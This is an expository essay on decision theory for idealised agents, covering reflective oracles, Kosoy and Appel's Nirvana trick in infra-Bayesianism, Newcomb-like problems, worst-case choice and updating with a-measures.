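Wyeth and colleagues describe how such a program chooses between two actions a and b, whose values V lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether a second program prints 1 with a probability above one half, where that second program prints 1 with probability

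½ · (V(a) − V(b) + 1)

If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, this probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. Because the procedure is a program with oracle access, other agents that use the oracle can include it among their hypotheses.

The completed model has no missing probability, so nobody has to assign a utility to stopping. A hypothesis can still predict the agent's destruction, but only through ordinary observations and rewards.

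This doesn't protect an agent from a bad prior. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* considers agents that are nearly certain they will go to "hell", a state of permanently minimal reward, if they depart from some fixed policy. They follow that policy unless its prospects are already very poor. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two agents with such priors can repeat fixed patterns forever, even though one of them could win more often by changing. The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Agents that explore this way eventually play policies that none of them could improve on by more than a small amount.

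### What the oracle costs

The main drawback is that the completions are arbitrary. Wyeth and colleagues note that two programs with the same output probabilities may receive different completions from the same oracle. In the safe-or-risky example, a completion could give the risky policy any value from 0.421 to 0.895, so the agent's choice might depend on a number that nobody chose and is unrelated to the world.

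Meulemans and colleagues consider this a conceptual drawback but not a serious one for prediction, since the agent's forecasts still converge on the truth in any computable environment. That convergence only covers histories that actually occur. After a history of probability zero, a program may never produce an answer, and the oracle then fills in a made-up one. This is harmless for prediction, but an agent that predicts its own actions may be certain that it won't take some action and still need a value for taking it.

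The oracle's arbitrary choice of how to fill in missing probability can also help produce an equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player mixes between heads and tails only if both have the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs almost always break such ties, and so prevent the players from learning to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their own result covers only countably many environments, which rules out arbitrary payoff changes, and that the oracle's control over missing probability is enough to make the two values exactly equal.

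All of this assumes that the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for separate people but reasonable for a single agent modelling itself.

Programs can also only approximate a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* approximates one by searching a tree of partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle answers the first k questions with precision 2^(−k). The search runs the programs in those questions for k steps, checks the answers against the results, and backtracks if no consistent extension exists. Some other reflective oracles can't be approximated even this way.

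Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle that doesn't fill in the missing probability, so the designer again has to decide what stopping is worth. The oracle answers questions about the predictions of one universal mixture, whose programs may also consult it, and leaves out the probability of programs that never answer. But all agents have to share the same prior, and each may consult the oracle only a bounded number of times per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

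## The Nirvana trick: rewarding the agent when a prediction of it is false

The two cells of the payoff table where the forecast is false cause the trouble in Newcomb's problem, even though no probability is missing. Kosoy and Appel's remedy, published in 2020, keeps both cells but changes their value. The agent treats the forecast as a matter of Knightian uncertainty and gets an imaginary reward if the forecast is false. The remedy needs no reflective oracle, because the agent doesn't have to predict itself.

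### Writing the policy into the environment

Because a policy-dependent environment takes the agent's policy π as an input, its probabilities have the form μ(o | π, h, a). Kosoy and Appel turn it into a set of ordinary environments and let the agent choose among policies in four steps:

1. List every deterministic policy σ, meaning every policy that gives one definite action after each history.
2. For each σ, fix the policy input at σ. The result, μ_σ(o | h, a) = μ(o | σ, h, a), is an ordinary environment, because it no longer depends on the agent's real policy.
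3. Add a special observation called Nirvana, which ends the history and carries an infinite reward. Whenever the agent's action differs from the one σ gives, μ_σ sends the agent to Nirvana.
4. Choose the policy π for which the minimum of EU(π, μ_σ) over all σ is highest.

The second step is like taking a function of x and y and setting y to 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves a family of functions of x alone. A problem with n situations and two actions in each has 2^n deterministic policies and so 2^n environments. Kosoy and Appel also describe a finite version, in which Nirvana gives the maximum reward forever, but it works for fewer problems.

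Murphy picks σ after the agent chooses π. If σ differs from π and the difference is revealed, the agent receives an infinite reward, which is the worst outcome for Murphy. Murphy therefore sets σ equal to π, so the agent compares policies by EU(π, μ_π), which is what each policy would earn in the original policy-dependent environment.

### Newcomb's problem with and without Nirvana

Newcomb's problem has two deterministic policies, so the set contains two environments. The environment with one-boxing written in has a full opaque box, and the environment with two-boxing written in has an empty one.

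| | One-boxing written in | Two-boxing written in | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box, with Nirvana | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent two-boxes without Nirvana, because that guarantees it $1,000, but one-boxes and gets the million when Nirvana is added. Murphy can't lower this payoff by mixing the two environments, because even a tiny chance of Nirvana makes the expected utility infinite.

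The trick does not always lead to one-boxing. Suppose a fair coin toss, rather than a prediction of the agent, decides whether the opaque box is filled. The box then has an even chance of being full in both environments, whichever policy is written in. Once Murphy has matched σ to π, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

Now suppose the predictor does respond to the agent's policy but is right only 90 per cent of the time. The agent should go to Nirvana only when it departs from the written-in policy, not whenever the predictor errs, because the probabilities already account for the predictor's errors. With one-boxing written in, the box is full with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff is $900,000. With two-boxing written in, the box is full with probability 0.1, so the expected payoff is $101,000. The threshold for one-boxing is again an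 accuracy of 50.05 per cent.

Because Nirvana is imaginary, the model needs to represent the predictor's accuracy correctly. An agent that models the predictor as perfect one-boxes because it expects to get at least a million. If the real predictor makes a mistake, the agent opens an empty box and gets nothing to make up for it. A designer who thinks the predictor might make a mistake has to include the probability of one in the model, which lowers the value of one-boxing.

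Aryal and colleagues tested an agent against an imperfect predictor without using Nirvana at all. Their agent computes a separate set of possibilities for each policy it considers, so a policy never meets a forecast that someone made for a different one. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

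q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

and the agent's expected reward is 10q + (1 − p). This increases with p when 20α is greater than 11, so one-boxing is best above an accuracy of 0.55 and two-boxing below it. The simulated agent followed this rule. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, however, so the experiment confirms that the agent can work out the best policy from a correct model. It doesn't test whether an agent could find out that it faces a predictor.

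### Why the agent may not toss a coin

Aryal and colleagues let their agent randomise, but the infinite version of the Nirvana trick allows only deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a private coin to decide between one-boxing and two-boxing would depart half the time from whichever policy was written into the environment. It would then have an even chance of infinite reward in both environments, so its worst-case expected reward would also be infinite. It would prefer tossing the coin to anything else it could do, in this problem and in most others.

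Kosoy and Appel therefore treat sources of randomness as part of the environment, which the agent can decide to use. In the Death in Damascus problem, for example, Death forecasts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. Suppose survival is worth 100, and the agent can buy, for a price of 1, a fair coin whose result Death can't foresee. Going straight to either city is worth 0, since Murphy matches the forecast to the policy. Buying the coin and going to the city it selects is also a deterministic policy, and it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49, so the agent buys the coin.

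This restriction is less limiting than it seems. An agent that treats its own randomness as private and perfect makes an assumption about the world that may be false. If the coin is part of the environment, the model can also allow for a coin that is biased or that the predictor can read.

### Murphy must always have a way to avoid Nirvana

The Nirvana trick works only if the agent never reaches Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that, for every policy, the set contain an environment in which that policy has no chance of reaching Nirvana. The four steps above guarantee this because they put μ_π in the set for every π, but the condition can fail if someone writes the set by hand.

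Suppose a designer is so sure her agent will one-box that she includes only the environment that has a prediction of one-boxing written into it. In that environment, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing leads to Nirvana. The worst-case reward for two-boxing is therefore infinite, so the agent takes both boxes. It does so only because the designer left out the environment for two-boxing, which she thought she would never need. The real predictor foresaw the agent's choice and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

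A small chance of Nirvana distorts the agent's choices as much as a certainty does. If some policy reaches Nirvana with a probability of one in a billion in every permitted environment, the agent will give up any finite amount of real utility to follow that policy.

Kosoy and Appel add a related condition because they also evaluate plans that cover only the first few steps. An environment might be free of Nirvana for a thousand steps and then lead to it whatever the agent does. Over those thousand steps it looks like an environment Murphy could use, but no complete policy can avoid Nirvana in it. The added condition stops such environments from lowering the value of short plans.

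If these conditions hold, every policy's worst case comes from an environment without Nirvana. We can then drop Nirvana and keep only a list that gives, for each policy, the probability distributions over histories that Murphy might really choose. Kosoy and Appel call this list a *belief function*.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

*Updateless decision theory* tells an agent to pick the policy with the highest expected utility before it has observed anything, and then to follow that policy whatever it observes. Kosoy and Appel prove that their agent does this when it is certain which policy-dependent environment it is in.

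Their theorem is somewhat more general. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments, and let EU(π, e) be the expected utility of π in e when e also receives π as its policy input. The belief function for S lists, for each π, the distributions over histories that the members of S produce. The theorem states that the policies with the highest worst-case value under this belief function are exactly the ones that maximise

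min EU(π, e), with e ranging over S

If S has only one member, the agent has nothing to minimise over and maximises EU(π, e). The theorem applies to belief functions, which do not include Nirvana. The set of environments with Nirvana gives the same answer if every false prediction has some chance of being detected. This condition can fail when a perfect predictor fills a transparent box according to what the agent would do on seeing it full.

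The theorem also needs a continuity condition, which limits how strongly the distant future can affect the present. For every ε above zero there must be a time n such that, if two policies agree up to time n, the probabilities of present events under the two policies differ by at most ε in every environment in S. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to one-box forever, because then a change of plan for round one million would empty the box today.

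Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor gives the agent a reward of 1 − 1/n today if the agent will first two-box in round n, and nothing if it will never two-box. Ignoring all other payoffs, the agent always does better by delaying two-boxing one more round, but it gets nothing if it delays forever.

Unlike Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing informative before it acts, *counterfactual mugging* shows what is distinctive about updateless choice. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. If the written-in policy is to pay, an agent that pays has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the written-in policy is to refuse, an agent that refuses gets nothing. If the agent's policy differs from the written-in one,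 the agent has an even chance of Nirvana, because tails comes up half the time and exposes the mismatch. The agent therefore settles on paying before the toss. Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves both this problem and Newcomb's.

### How this differs from evidential decision theory

*Evidential decision theory* values an action by the average utility of the cases in which the agent takes it. An evidential agent that gives no credence to false predictions will one-box in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer always finds the box full. Some readers of Kosoy and Appel's work have therefore suspected that the Nirvana trick is evidential decision theory with an infinite reward in place of a probability of zero. They are right in Newcomb's problem, where both agents compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and ignore the two cases in which the prediction is false.

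The two theories differ in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails. An evidential agent conditions on tails and no longer considers heads. Paying now loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent also updates on tails, but it keeps track of what it stood to gain if the coin had landed heads.

It does this by storing each possibility as an *a-measure*, a pair (m, b). Here m is a probability measure that needn't add up to one, and b is a constant amount of utility. The agent values a policy by its expected utility under m plus b. After an observation, it cuts m down to the histories that fit the observation, and adds to b the expected utility of the histories it has just cut away. Aryal and colleagues write the rule as

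(m, b) → (m · L, b + m((1 − L) · U))

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and m(f) stands for the sum of f weighted by m.

In the environment with paying written in, the lost heads branch was worth 0.5 × $10,000, so b becomes 5,000, and m gives tails a weight of 0.5. Paying is therefore worth 5,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and refusing leads to Nirvana. In the environment with refusing written in, b is 0, refusing is worth 0, and paying leads to Nirvana. The agent pays because the worst case is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as before the toss. The full update also rescales these values, but that doesn't change their order.

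The constant b, then, separates the agent from an evidential one, and Nirvana has little to do with it. This gives some support to a blunter complaint, that one might as well cross out the impossible cells as fill them with an infinite reward that ensures they are ignored. The belief function does cross them out, and it leads to the same choices. When someone has already described the problem correctly, the designer supplies the fact that forecasts match policies, and the trick only restates it. But the trick expresses that fact as a set of ordinary environments, so the agent can treat a predictor like anything else it is uncertain about, with the same decision rule and the same update. Kosoy replies that a theory should be judged by whether its agents can learn to do well in such problems, which is harder than solving one already written out for them.

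She has also said that a more general form of the theory can do without the Nirvana state. In that form, if the agent departs from the policy written into the environment, the environment assigns no probability to any observation. For this to deter Murphy, the missing probability has to count as the best possible outcome. AIXI with positive rewards instead treats missing probability as the worst possible outcome.

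### Best-case choice with an infinite penalty

An infinite reward keeps false predictions out of the calculation only because Murphy chooses the worst case for the agent and so avoids that reward. For an optimistic agent, which ranks policies by their highest expected utility over the set, an infinite penalty for false predictions can serve the same purpose.

| Rule | Value of a false prediction | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Choice |
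|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | +∞ | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Worst case | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | No preference |
| Best case | −∞ | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Best case | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ | No preference |

Penalizing false predictions is useless under worst-case choice, because Murphy can always pick a prediction that differs from the agent's policy. Every policy then receives the penalty and is equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

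The value of the special outcome therefore has to suit the decision rule, and for some rules no infinite value works. One example is the rule from the previous section that averages the worst and best continuations. Both policies in Newcomb's problem average infinity if false predictions earn an infinite reward, and minus infinity if they incur an infinite penalty, so the rule can't rank them. A Bayesian who gives each of the two environments a fixed positive probability has the same problem. These agents would have to exclude the false predictions some other way, for instance with a belief function.

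Pessimistic and optimistic agents both one-box in Newcomb's problem, so it can't settle which kind an agent should be. Their choices differ when something besides the forecast is uncertain. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, the bet on heads is worth at most $6, the bet on tails at most $7, and the sure payment $5.20. The optimist bets on tails, which may be worth as little as $4, while the maximin agent takes the $5.20.

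### The case for worst-case choice

Many people find maximin unreasonable even when no predictor is involved. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against the rule, describes a Bayesian agent called Paranoid Perry, who assumes that an adversary will resolve anything ambiguous. The essay grants that Perry's caution has some appeal, since people do avoid big gambles and try to make sure they will be all right if everything goes wrong, but it finds Perry irrational and rejects maximin for the same reason. A reader of Kosoy and Appel objected that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't choose his plans by how well they would turn out if he did.

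Kosoy defends the rule by pointing to a guarantee it provides. Suppose an agent's class of hypotheses is learnable and the agent cares enough about the distant future. If the true environment satisfies one of those hypotheses, the agent will get at least about as much expected utility as the best policy for that hypothesis can guarantee. Choosing by the best case provides no comparable guarantee, since the optimist who bets on tails because it might be worth $7 isn't guaranteed more than $4.

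Kosoy has also mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can be expressed as a worst-case problem. Under this theorem, given a list of increasingly strict requirements on a policy, some worst-case problem has a solution that meets the strictest requirement any policy can meet. Maximin would then be more a common format for guarantees than a matter of temperament, but the theorem is hard to assess without a published proof.

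Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, already fits the format. It minimises the largest gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned in the same environment. This is the same as applying maximin after subtracting, from the utility in each environment, the most that any policy could have earned there. In the coin example, the largest gaps are $4 for heads, $2 for tails and $1.80 for the sure $5.20, so the sure payment is also the best choice under minimax regret.

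All these guarantees no longer hold if the true environment satisfies none of the agent's hypotheses. Critics can fairly object that an agent that can't list every possibility knows its worst case no better than its average case. Kosoy answers that a hypothesis in the form of a set is easier to satisfy than realizability, which a prior over complete environments needs and an embedded agent can't count on. Such a hypothesis requires only that the universe have some simple property, such as a bound on how often a coin lands heads.

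A maximin agent can miss out on a lot of reward even when its guarantee holds. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, one lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities again before every pull. The maximin agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 per pull. It does so even if the first lever gives rewards more often for a long time, because an adversary might be raising that lever's probability only to lower it once the agent switches. If there is no adversary and the probabilities happen to stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gets 0.3 less per pull, on average, than it would from the first lever. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent that started with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose the second lever.

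This pessimism is more limited than the stroke example suggests. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, so it weights an accident with a known probability of one in a million by that probability. It also applies maximin only within each hypothesis, and a hypothesis can cap the probability of a stroke. Another hypothesis may be that a meteor is about to kill the agent whatever it does, but this adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice.

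A threat does affect the agent's choice if the agent can do something about it, and the choice can then depend heavily on which uncertainties the designer treats as probabilities and which as Knightian. Suppose an agent can carry on as usual or burn all its fuel so that no enemy can use it. In a normal world, carrying on is worth 1 and burning the fuel is worth 0.3. In a hostile world, carrying on is worth 0 in the worst case and burning the fuel is worth 0.5. If these are two hypotheses and the hostile one has a probability of 5 per cent, carrying on is worth 0.95 and burning the fuel 0.31. The agent burns its fuel only if it thinks a hostile world is more than about 58 per cent likely. But if the designer puts both worlds into a single hypothesis and gives them no probabilities, the worst cases are 0 for carrying on and 0.3 for burning the fuel, so the agent burns its fuel however unlikely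 the enemy is.

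## How large the reward must be, and what an infinite one costs

An infinite reward for Nirvana is far more than most decision problems need. Murphy has a reason to predict the agent correctly once a false prediction would do the agent more good than harm. The reward needed for this depends on how likely the agent is to expose a false prediction, and on how much the prediction harms the agent if it is not exposed.

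### The threshold

Let a be the expected utility of a policy when the environment predicts it correctly. If the prediction is false, the agent has a probability p of acting against it and reaching Nirvana, which is worth V. Otherwise the error stays hidden and the agent's expected utility is m. A false prediction is therefore worth pV + (1 − p)m to the agent, and Murphy gains nothing from it if this is at least a. For V greater than m, the condition is

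p ≥ (a − m)/(V − m)

With a = 0.9, m = 0.1 and V = 1, p must be at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If p is 0.5, the false prediction is worth 0.55, so Murphy uses it and the agent values the policy at 0.55 instead of 0.9. To prevent this, V would have to be at least 1.7. It would have to be at least 80.1 at p = 0.01 and about 800,000 at p = 0.000001. An infinite V is enough for any positive p, but at p = 0 the agent never reaches Nirvana, so no reward is large enough.

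Undervaluing a policy doesn't always change the agent's choice. In the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and takes it to town only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Suppose he is right 99 per cent of the time. Dying is worth 0 to the agent, living and paying 0.4, and living without paying 0.5. When the written-in policy matches the agent's, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

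Now let Nirvana be worth 1. If the written-in policy is to refuse, an agent that would pay has only a 1 per cent chance of getting a ride and exposing the mismatch. Its policy is worth 0.01 in this environment, far below 0.396, so Murphy chooses this environment. The agent still pays, but only because refusing is worth even less, at 0.005, which is a poor reason for the right answer. If it could also walk out of the desert, and walking were worth 0.05, it would walk and give up a policy worth 0.396. It would pay instead if Nirvana were worth more than 5, but Murphy would still gain from the false prediction until Nirvana was worth 39.6.

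It doesn't matter if the agent rarely exposes a false prediction, provided the prediction does no harm until then. Suppose a blackmailer can predict whether the agent would pay if it received his letter. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the agent's house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. Termites have a probability of 10 per cent and cost $1,000,000. An agent that refuses loses $100,000 on average. One that pays loses another $900, because it gets the letter whenever there are no termites. If the written-in policy is to pay, an agent that refuses gets the letter 90 per cent of the time and exposes the error by refusing. In the other 10 per cent of cases it has termites and no letter, and loses the $1,000,000 it would have lost anyway. Nirvana therefore needs to be worth only as much as an ordinary day without losses, however common termites are.

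In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, if Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent loses the $10,000 on heads but can prove the prediction wrong only on tails. With a = $4,950, m = $0 and Nirvana worth $10,000, p must be at least 0.495. The fair coin gives p = 0.5, which is barely enough.

### When exposure comes late

In the bounded version of the trick, Nirvana pays the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever. Its value at the start then depends on when the agent reaches it, because the agent discounts later rewards. The total utility of a history with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

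U = (1 − γ) · Σ γⁿ · rₙ

Without discounting, the totals of endless histories could be infinite and impossible to compare, as *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains for losses.

Nirvana from step t onwards adds γᵗ to the total. Suppose the agent gets 0.9 per step when the environment predicts it correctly, and 0.1 per step under a false prediction until it exposes the error at step t. The false prediction is then worth

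0.1 · (1 − γᵗ) + γᵗ = 0.1 + 0.9γᵗ

This is at least 0.9 when γᵗ is at least 0.89, the same threshold as before. Exposing the error with certainty at step t therefore has the same effect as exposing it immediately with probability γᵗ. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has to expose the error by step 1. With a factor of 0.99 it has until step 11, and with 0.999 until step 117. If the agent exposes the error at step t only with probability p, pγᵗ has to meet the threshold.

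A designer might prefer a large finite reward to an infinite one. If ordinary utilities run from 0 to 1 and every false prediction has at least a one in a thousand chance of being exposed immediately, a Nirvana worth 1,000 is always enough. But no single lower limit on this chance holds across all problems, and a larger reward also does more harm when the agent actually expects to reach Nirvana.

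### Infinite and unbounded utilities under averaging

An infinite reward is safe only when Murphy, the adversary that chooses the worst case for the agent, decides whether the agent receives it. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would accept any finite loss for even the smallest chance of Nirvana, and it would value a large chance no more than a tiny one.

Even if every reward is finite, an averaging agent's expected utilities can be infinite or undefined when the rewards have no upper limit. This could happen if a designer set the value of Nirvana at 1/p for each problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) showed that if an agent gives some probability to every computable environment consistent with its data, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values if and only if it is bounded. In *Convergence of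 Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the argument to agents that keep interacting with their environment. If utility depends on the agent's observations and has no computable upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower bound either, the expected utility is always undefined.

Utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 2, the second 1/4 and 4, and the third 1/8 and 8, each adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum grows without limit. De Blanc shows that the same problem arises for any prior over all computable environments if the probability of the nth program never falls below some positive computable function of n. The largest number that any of the first n programs prints exceeds every computable function of n for infinitely many n. For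 each of these numbers, there is an environment that reproduces the agent's history so far and then delivers at least that much utility, whatever the agent does. Infinitely many of these environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility. More evidence can't remove them, since they agree with all of it.

de Blanc suggests a bounded utility function as the simplest way out. One could also drop some computable environments from the prior, or let utility depend on more than the agent's observations. An uncomputable utility function can work too. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite.

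Infinite expected values can also make an agent abandon its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* discusses cases in which one option is better whatever the agent learns, yet isn't better overall. In John Broome's version, one envelope holds 2ⁿ dollars and another holds twice as much, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹. Each envelope has an infinite expected value, although every possible payoff is finite. The agent picks an envelope at random and looks inside. If it finds $1, the other envelope holds $2. If it finds any larger sum, the other envelope holds half as much with probability 3/5 and twice as much with probability 2/5, which is 10 per cent more on average. The agent therefore always wants to switch after looking, even though the two envelopes were equally good before it looked.

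### Randomised policies

With an infinite reward, policies must be deterministic, because an agent that tossed a private coin would have some chance of reaching Nirvana whichever policy was written into the environment. Using a finite reward shows how this distortion builds up.

In Newcomb's problem, let x be the agent's chance of two-boxing. With one-boxing written in, the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability 1 − x and Nirvana with probability x. With two-boxing written in, it gets $1,000 with probability x and Nirvana with probability 1 − x. The agent's best choice of x makes the two environments equally good, unless a definite action is better still. If Nirvana is worth $2,000,000, they are equal when

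1,000,000 + 1,000,000x = 2,000,000 − 1,999,000x

which gives x = 1/3, to a close approximation. The last column of the table assumes that the real predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's chance of one-boxing, as a fully accurate predictor does in the model of Aryal and colleagues.

| Value of Nirvana | Preferred chance of two-boxing | Worst case by the agent's calculation | Real expected payoff |
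|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 33.3% | $1,333,444 | $666,889 |
| $10,000,000 | 47.4% | $5,263,382 | $526,765 |
| Infinite | Anything strictly between 0 and 100% | Infinite | Between $1,000 and $1,000,000 |

A reward that just matches the best correctly predicted outcome does no harm here. With larger rewards, the agent mixes more and earns less, even though it expects to earn more. With an infinite reward, it has no reason to prefer one mixture to another, so it may two-box 99 per cent of the time.

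### Updating without abandoning the plan

The a-measures (m, b) introduced above keep an agent's later choices in line with its original plan, and Kosoy and Appel motivate them with a small example. A fair coin lands, the agent sees the result, and it says "heads" or "tails". The environment is one of two, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which:

| Coin and answer | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
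|---|---|---|
| Tails, agent says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails, agent says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heads, agent says "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Heads, agent says "heads" | 1 | 0 |

Saying "tails" after tails can only help. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Before the toss, a maximin agent therefore plans to always say "tails", which guarantees it 0.5.

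Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately and forgets the tails branch, either answer may earn 1 or 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Yet one answer was better before the toss, and the environments have not changed.

The tails branch still matters because it was worth 0.5 in Copy and only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The update stores these amounts in b, and m gives heads a weight of 0.5 in both environments. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in Copy and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

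Leaving m unnormalised also preserves how strongly each distribution predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, an agent that scaled both back up to one would ignore this fiftyfold difference. But without b, Murphy could choose a distribution just because its weight was small. If a policy earns 0.8 in every branch under both distributions, the surviving parts contribute 0.4 and 0.008, so Murphy would choose the distribution that predicted the observation worse. Adding the values stored in b, 0.4 and 0.792, brings both totals back to 0.8.

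The full update then puts the values back on a standard scale. In the coin example, it subtracts the smaller b, 0.25, from both environments. It then divides by 0.5, the difference between the worst-case value when the agent gets a utility of 1 in every history after heads (0.75) and the worst-case value when it gets 0 in all of them (0.25). The updated values are 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", in the same order as before.

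This divisor also replaces the probability of the observation when the agent updates its prior over several hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it measures how much events after the observation can still change the worst case. If they can't change it, the divisor is zero and the agent discards the hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general result called *dynamic consistency*. If two policies differ only in what the agent does after history h, the one with the better continuation by the updated values was also better at the start.

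One reader questioned whether an agent should want this. He changed the example so that saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in Reverse Heads. An agent that looks only at the heads branch would then prefer "heads", which earns at least 0.1, to "tails", which may earn nothing. The update still selects "tails", because its worst case over both branches is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for "heads". Kosoy replied that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, which also ties an agent to its earlier beliefs. Learning theorists judge an algorithm by how well it does from the standpoint of its prior, so a good algorithm has to keep to that standpoint. She accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning.

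Her defence is convincing for a designer who chooses a policy before the coin lands, because consistency gives the guarantee of 0.5. It is less convincing for someone who made no plan and starts deliberating only after seeing heads. Another reader doubted that the requirement suits a bounded agent whose whole model of the world changes as it learns. The usual arguments for consistency involve bets that exploit an agent when it returns to much the same situation, and such an agent may never do so. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets.

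### Nirvana in a branch that did not occur

Storing utility from other branches causes trouble if one of them contains an infinite reward. Suppose the agent plans to say "tails" after tails, but the policy written into some environment says "heads" there. In that environment, the agent has a 0.5 probability of reaching Nirvana after tails. If the coin lands heads, the update multiplies 0.5 by infinity and adds the result to b.

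The pair (m, ∞) is not an a-measure because b must be finite, and subtracting a finite amount from an infinite b, or dividing it by one, leaves it infinite. Kosoy and Appel's update therefore first removes every a-measure that gives Nirvana a positive probability in a branch that did not occur, then calculates b for the rest. Nirvana in the branch that occurred stays, because the agent may still reach it.

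Removing the environments with infinite b doesn't change what the agent does. Murphy would never pick one, because it is infinitely good whatever the agent does next. Some environment always remains, because Kosoy and Appel require at least one without Nirvana for every policy.

If Nirvana instead gives a reward of 1 per step, b rises by at most 0.5 and the update doesn't have to remove anything. Murphy can then still choose the environment after heads, even with the false prediction, if the agent's total there is low enough.

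### Negative measures and mixtures

Infinity also interferes with the mathematics that Kosoy and Appel use to compare hypotheses. Two sets of a-measures can look different and still have the same worst case for every utility function. To give all such sets one standard form, they add every point that can never lower the minimum. Some of the points they add along the way have *negative* measure. For instance, a pair with a measure of −0.2 on some outcome and a b of 0.2 is worth

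0.2 − 0.2 · U

where U is the utility of the outcome. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this is never negative, so Murphy gains nothing when it is added to another point. But if the outcome is Nirvana and U is infinite, the pair is worth minus infinity. Murphy would always choose it, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore forbid negative measure on Nirvana and carry out this step only on the part of the set without Nirvana. With a Nirvana worth 1, the pair is worth exactly zero and needs no special rule.

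Infinite Nirvana also complicates combining hypotheses into a prior. Ordinarily, Murphy picks one possibility from each hypothesis, and the agent averages them using the hypotheses' weights. But directly mixing sets that contain infinite Nirvana breaks one of the conditions for a well-formed hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel instead remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, mix the remaining belief functions, and then put Nirvana back. They expect a reward of 1 per step to make this workaround unnecessary as well.

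### What the bounded version gains and loses

The bounded version can describe some situations that the infinite one can't. Suppose two robots see different lights, one red and one blue, and the robot that saw red makes a copy of itself. At first, half of the robots have seen red, but after the copying, two thirds remember seeing it. No single ordinary environment gives red both probabilities. One infra-Bayesian model of such a population lets Murphy choose a time n and guess the robots' policy up to n. The model simulates the population and picks one robot's history at random, which the agent then experiences. The agent goes to Nirvana if it departs from the guessed policy, and otherwise after time n.

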